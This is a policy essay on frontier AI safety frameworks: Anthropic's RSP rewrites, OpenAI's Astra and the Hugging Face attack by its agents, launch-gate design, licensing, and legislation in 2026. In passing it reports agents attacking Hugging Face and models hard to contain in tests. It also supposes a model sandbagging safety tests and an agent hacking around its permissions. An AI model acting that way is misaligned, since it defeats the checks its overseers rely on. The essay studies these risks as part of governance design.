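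In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaced some of the old requirements with a published "roadmap" of safety goals that it grades itself on and regular published reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a narrower promise, in an appendix about competitors, to delay a dangerous model if the company has a significant lead.

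Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to thresholds that had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards on its own. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also mentioned "heightened competition".

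The argument about impossible safeguards isn't very persuasive on its own, because the pause was supposed to cover that situation. The argument about competition is better, because if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies carried on, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would lose its influence over the others. But that was just as true in 2023, when it would have been much easier for Anthropic to say so. Version 2 of the policy did let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but many readers understood the pause as unconditional. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

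Later changes strengthened the policy in one respect and probably weakened it in another. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, ask for outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The same month it clarified one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Some readers had thought a model would cross it by doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic specified that the model would have to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic says this didn't significantly change the policy, but the threshold is probably harder to reach under this reading, since progress also depends on how many chips researchers have. The version in force in early December was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July.

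### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their promises depend on what their competitors do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after checking that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk and announcing it publicly. Google DeepMind's framework recommends its safeguards to the whole industry, and the company says its own use of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

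| | Added or tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Regular risk reports; outside review in some cases (2026) | Tests every six months instead of three (2024); promise to pause regardless of competitors (2026) |
| **OpenAI** | Reports on whether safeguards are good enough for launch (2025) | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk; requirements adjustable if a competitor lacks safeguards (2025) |
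| **Google DeepMind** | Recommended security levels; threshold for harmful manipulation; review of some large uses inside the company (2025) | Use of safeguards may depend on competitors (2025) |

These frameworks now cover more risks and require more documents than their first versions did. But the companies also loosened them, mainly in the parts that could force a company to stop while its competitors carried on, as deterrence theory would predict.

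*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026. By then the company had early evidence that a model called Astra might reach "Critical", the framework's top threshold for hacking. Both companies have therefore revised their rules as their models approached the level at which the rules would matter most. At that point a company learns what is wrong with its rules, but it also has the most to gain from softening them. Readers can't tell from the published text whether fixing mistakes or softening the rules was the stronger motive.

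### Releases that changed

The best evidence that a voluntary framework changed a product comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards, known as ASL-3, that its policy required for such a model. These included classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy.

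But the launch may have influenced the policy too. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the same standard so that it no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the ability to exploit flaws really had jumped, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic also released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

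Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of a danger the model posed, but explained in the model's documentation that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales for safety. It is weak evidence that the company's written rules made it do so, though people often cite the case as a success for frontier safety frameworks. The policy may have helped indirectly, since Anthropic already had people whose job was to test for dangerous abilities before a launch.

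OpenAI's framework had a more direct effect on Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI later released it with additional protections.

The framework's effect on Astra is harder to separate from that of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. That is a substantial burden for a company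 short of chips, but OpenAI accepted it only after an embarrassing incident.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

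Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It may extend the delay in releasing its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly better model for research on the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

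Nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he wants, and didn't say that the Responsible Scaling Policy had required it. This weakens the case that companies need a written promise to slow down. But outsiders can't rely much on such decisions, because the executives who chose the delay can end it whenever they like. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have minded, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

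### Reports that came late or not at all

Several companies launched models without the safety reports that outsiders expected. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

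In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it wouldn't publish one, because the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework and published it in August. It also launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report in August.

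Google and OpenAI both relied on a definition to claim that their commitments didn't apply. The employers who told researchers that New York City's hiring law didn't apply to them did much the same. But no regulator or court can overrule a company's reading of a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's reading was at least reasonable, since it had already released more capable models.

Companies also meet some promises early. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it.

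### What employees say

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

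"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But employees have also spoken publicly. Earlier in 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to help pace the technology, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Both companies endorsed the letter. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

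The early frameworks were weak on internal models because they concentrated on what a model could do once customers had it. The Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI hadn't released. The frameworks have begun to address this gap. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models and describes a review done before staff start using a new model.

### Did the commitments change anything?

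On one reading, the commitments gradually turned good intentions into practice and then law. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to have one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this "Race to the Top" works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

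That could well happen, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the story comes from the head of the company that benefits from it. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks without Anthropic's influence.

Companies may instead have promised what they were already doing. This explanation fits the White House commitments fairly well. OpenAI had red-teamed GPT-4 and published a report on its risks months before it signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% in Wang and colleagues' scoring, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Every company had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Nobody scored the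 companies before they signed, so the commitments' effect on the scores is unknown.

Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's safeguards for Astra followed from thresholds the companies had already written into their voluntary frameworks, and both went beyond what the companies had been doing in 2023. The frameworks probably also influenced the law, since legislators required the same kind of document that the companies had invented. This partly suited the companies, because a law that lets developers write their own thresholds is less burdensome than a licensing requirement.

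In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic went further in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

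### What outsiders cannot see

Much of this record comes from the companies' own accounts. Outsiders can read a company's framework, but they usually can't tell whether the tests were thorough or whether a manager overruled a worried engineer. Academics have hardly studied these companies from the inside. Anthropic removes some material from its public risk reports for reasons including security and trade secrets, and its policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances.

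The laws that now require frameworks don't necessarily cover everything a company has promised. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to help comply with those laws. A goal that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore still be voluntary, as it was in 2023.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. They could see whether a safety team's objections delay a launch, which readers can't learn from a published framework. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators are free to publish. Until now, outsiders have mostly learned about rushed tests from employees who decided to talk, as happened with GPT-4o. Employees have less reason to tell a newspaper about a launch their company quietly postponed, so the public record may miss some cases in which a commitment worked.

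## How frontier safety commitments could be designed to reach engineers

OpenAI could compress its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week without clearly breaking its commitments to the White House, because they didn't specify how long testing should take or what should follow a bad result. A more careful commitment would have specified both before launch planning began. Nobody has compared different ways of writing such commitments, so anyone designing one has to rely on evidence from code review, login security and factory audits, and use judgement where that evidence falls short.

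### What a vague promise leaves open

Suppose a company promises, "We will test for dangerous capabilities before release." An engineer on the launch team can't tell from this whether a small update counts as a release, and the safety team can't tell whether it has the authority to stop one. The company could keep the promise by running a test the night before the launch, even if nobody read the result.

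A safety commitment needs to be tied to a specific decision that someone makes, such as whether to copy a model to the servers that customers use. Facebook's developers, for example, fixed most of the bugs that the code-analysis tool Infer reported during code review, but almost none of those it reported in a separate list.

Someone also has to be responsible for the test, and it shouldn't be the person responsible for the launch date. Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator kept quiet about a test pilot's alarming result while Boeing set their pay and deadlines. A safety team that can only advise has a similar problem, because the launch team can ignore its advice.

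A vague promise is weakest when a deadline is close. In a hypothetical example, each week of delay costs the product team $5 million, and the extra computers and staff needed to finish the safety tests on time cost $300,000. The team has no reason to pay for them if the launch can go ahead without the results, but if the launch would have to wait a week, paying saves the team $4.7 million. Changing only the default therefore makes the product team want the tests finished.

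A launch may contain an urgent security fix, so somebody needs the power to make exceptions to the approval gate. If nobody records those exceptions, the board can't tell whether the gate is working or managers keep overruling it.

### The promise rewritten

A hypothetical company might turn its safety commitment into an internal launch gate for one danger, a model that can hack into computer networks by itself.

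| Part | The rewritten commitment | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Nobody may give a new or retrained model to outsiders before this test. The release software refuses to run without a recorded pass | Evidence from ordinary software, including GitHub's login requirement |
| **Test** | The safety team sets the model 40 secret hacking tasks, with the tools a capable attacker would have | Volkswagen's fraud is evidence against predictable tests. The number and choice of tasks are judgement |
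| **Threshold** | Four or more successes stop the launch until the company adds safeguards and shows that they work | Statistics, once the company has decided how much danger to accept. That decision is judgement |
| **Decision-maker** | The head of safety, whom the company names, can refuse. Only the chief executive can overrule, in writing, and the board hears within a day | Mostly judgement, supported by practitioners' accounts and the Boeing case |
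| **Late results** | No result counts as a fail | Judgement. Deterrence theory predicts that it would help |
| **Outside check** | An auditor whom the company neither chooses nor pays directly repeats some of the tasks | A randomised trial, but of Indian factories |
| **Public record** | Within 30 days of launch, the company publishes the score, the dates of the test and launch, and any exception | Mixed. Medical journals can catch late registration by comparing dates, but many app privacy labels are wrong |

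The threshold is less obvious than it looks. Suppose the company decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it succeeds at 20% of such tasks. That model would average eight successes out of 40, so eight might seem the natural place to draw the line. But it would score seven or fewer, and pass, about 44% of the time. With the line at four, its chance of passing is

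P(3 or fewer successes) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.03.

The stricter line would also needlessly delay some much weaker models. One that succeeds at only 5% of the tasks would still score four or more about 14% of the time. The company could reduce both kinds of error by using more tasks, but it shouldn't let a model retry until it passes. If the dangerous model took five fresh versions of the test and only its lowest score counted, its chance of passing would rise from 3% to about 13%.

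This assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the model performs as well as it can. A model that detected the test and underperformed would defeat the gate, much as Volkswagen's cars defeated emissions tests. The rewrite also covers only hacking, so the company would need other tests for biological weapons or deception.

### Before the release

This gate would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the models involved. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) explained in *Frontier AI Regulation* why checks at release can come too late. Somebody may steal or leak a model first. Staff and paid testers use models well before the public does. A company might never release a model, but use it to develop other products. Other industries already have earlier checks. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can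 fly, and most laboratories that hold especially dangerous germs must register with the government and accept inspections.

A model can't be tested before it is trained, so approval to start training has to depend on the company's preparations. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The company could also schedule tests during the run and name someone who can stop it.

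It is hard to say which training runs should need approval. Several laws base their coverage on the amount of computing that goes into a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, will miss models that improve in other ways. A company's own gate could therefore also apply to long runs that make an existing model more capable.

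The next gate would come before staff or their AI agents can use a new model with access to the internet or the company's code. This is probably the most important addition to a release gate, and also the most annoying one for researchers, who may try out several versions a week and can't wait a week for each test. A workable compromise might be to run a quick automatic test on every version in a sealed environment, and the full 40 tasks before any version gets wider access. It is still unclear how quick the first test can be and remain useful.

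Updates raise a similar problem, as OpenAI learned from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask when an update is large enough that a developer should have to reapply for a licence. Companies need to answer the same question for their own gates. Suppose a company repeats the full test whenever a model's score on the quick test rises by five percentage points, and each update adds two. If engineers compare each version only with the one before, they will never repeat the full test, even after ten updates have added 20 points. They should repeat it at the third update if they compare each version with the last one that passed the full test.

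Some updates make a model safer, for example by fixing a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A company could release these after the quick test and run the full test afterwards. It would have to track how often teams describe their updates as urgent.

### When an agent does the work

The engineer who knows about the commitment may not be the one who releases the model, because an AI agent may write the code, run the tests and start the release. In a November letter about how far this has gone, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that OpenAI had valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

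Developers can put the commitment in the instruction files that AI agents read as they work. This is the most direct way to build a commitment into the workflow, since the agent gets the rule with the task. An agent also has no bonus that depends on the launch date, though its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks.

But the institute told the prime minister that there is no known method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Gao and colleagues want researchers to build benchmarks that test whether ethical instructions change what agents do. They also suggest that policymakers explain how each principle applies to configuring an agent, which would give developers more specific text to copy into their files than a sentence about fairness.

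Until such tests exist, it is safer to build the gate into an agent's permissions. The company can give the agent an account that can't release a model, change the 40 tasks, edit the results or switch off monitoring. It then matters much less whether the agent has understood the commitment. An agent that is good at hacking, which is the ability the test is meant to detect, might still find a way around its permissions.

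People can't approve everything an agent does. If a company's agents propose 500 changes a day and a careful review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 42 hours. That would occupy more than five people full-time, and they would soon start approving changes without reading them. It would make more sense to require human approval only for the few actions that could weaken the approval gate, and have someone review what those actions did afterwards.

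The head of safety may also be relying on a summary that an agent wrote. A second agent would catch some mistakes, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same things. It is therefore more valuable for the outside auditor to repeat the tasks than it would be at a company where people did the testing.

### The case for licensing

In all these designs, the chief executive can still overrule the gate or rewrite the commitment, as Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to consider requiring a licence to release the most capable models, and possibly one to develop them. They argue mainly that other enforcement penalises a company only after it has broken the rules, which is inadequate when the result could be a catastrophe. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already need permission to operate.

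"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) argued that licensing might be excessive for the models of the day and would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. It also called for good tests and expert regulators first, because a premature law could lock in bad rules or hold up safety research. The danger is easier to demonstrate now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models at the top of its scale for hacking. Good tests are still a problem, as Anthropic found with biological weapons.

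### The case against

Guha and colleagues argue that regulators can't set a sensible standard for a product without knowing what people will use it for. A crash test works because engineers know how cars crash, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. This is a strong argument against a licence that certifies a model as safe overall. It is weaker against a licence that covers a few specific dangers, since a regulator can measure a model's hacking ability without knowing what customers will use it for. Such a licence, like China's test for chatbots, would give no assurance about the dangers it leaves out.

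Their other worries are more practical. The government would struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Cheaper methods let small models match larger ones, so the number of models that need a licence could grow to more than the office can handle. Developers abroad could ignore the requirement. Reviews could also be too slow. The Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months to review standard drug applications in 2018, and a frontier model could be out of date in that time. Researchers also found that the agency may have become faster by accepting weaker evidence.

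A licence may be useful even if small and foreign developers eventually catch up. New abilities tend to appear first at a few large companies, so delaying those companies' models would give everyone else some time to fix their software. How much time depends on how far behind the small and foreign developers are.

Guha and colleagues also warn that controls can be aimed at the wrong target. For biological weapons, they suggest that controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials might work better than controlling language models. Anderljung and colleagues agree that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen their orders, so the two groups disagree partly about emphasis. Hackers don't need laboratories, so the argument is less convincing for cyberattacks.

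Some also suspect that large companies like licensing because it keeps out competitors. Some of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) notes that Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency. This is a good reason to exempt developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier, though it doesn't make the argument for licensing wrong.

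### Disclosure, liability and insurance

As an alternative, Guha and colleagues recommend that companies report harmful incidents and that outside auditors check their claims under government supervision. The government would learn about the risks without needing a large staff. Disclosure rules still have to define what must be reported, however, and the definitions in California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

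Lawmakers could also make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for using insurers as regulators because other market-based schemes reinvent what the mature insurance industry already does. Engineers would notice this if the insurer required a launch gate as a condition of cover. If an insurer charged a developer $20 million a year without the hacking test and $12 million with it, the developer would save money by running the test as long as it cost less than $8 million a year.

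Liability and insurance work better for moderate harms than for the worst ones. Insurers set prices largely from past losses, and AI has caused few large ones. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth from the company itself, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster.

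*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private regulators instead of models. These regulators would set standards and certify the developers that join them. In return, certified developers couldn't be held liable when other people misuse their models to cause harm. Private regulators might well hire experts more easily and update their tests faster than a government office. But they would depend on developers for business, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories they audited. The government would audit the private regulators and decide whether to renew their licences, so the scheme depends on how willing the government is to close down lenient regulators.

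### Pledges that harden into law

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad legal principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as everyone learns what works. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but need a more capable regulator. Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought self-regulation would not be enough alone but could build the tests and institutions that a law needs. Even Guha and colleagues noticed that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, with its testing before release and talk of outside verification, could easily become a licensing regime.

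Making voluntary commitments legally binding seems the most realistic approach, and three American states have already turned published frameworks into a legal duty. The drawback is that companies can weaken their pledges before they become binding, and companies have loosened theirs as their models became more capable. A law could discourage this by making each company's existing launch gate enforceable from a fixed date and requiring the regulator to agree to any later weakening. Companies might then write weaker gates before that date, so the regulator would need some minimum standards of its own.

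### Washington and London in late 2026

On 3 December the six companies in the White House's voluntary accord agreed on dates for keeping their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. These commitments are specific enough to check, but they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every date and still launch its next model before anyone had audited it. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026) also reports that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls will monitor.

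Three bills in Congress would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, with independent organisations doing the testing. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can impose independent monitors on every company.
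- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as release. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.
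- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the gaps in a release gate. But most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, engineers might not face its tests until July 2028. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, unlike an earlier Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

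Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his administration opposes heavy regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londono's employer, the Cato Institute, generally favours limited government.

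The administration itself has been less light-touch. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which companies could use new models, though a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it. Engineers can't prepare a model for the tests without seeing the framework, so even someone who dislikes regulation might prefer a published licensing law to the present arrangement.

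Who the testers report to also matters. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices. If the president's staff can influence the results, companies may try harder to please them than to pass the test.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate an international AI agreement called the "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he proposes that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check their work, and that AI should serve the public good. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on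 AI regulation* (2026) reports that the agreement will come before a dedicated British AI law.

The Compact is a list of voluntary principles for governments and developers. It doesn't yet set a threshold or a deadline, or give anyone the power to refuse a launch. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, and those could be specific enough for a company to build into its release process. Independent checks will be harder to arrange, because they require access to American companies' models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from Britain's testers until the United States had reviewed them.
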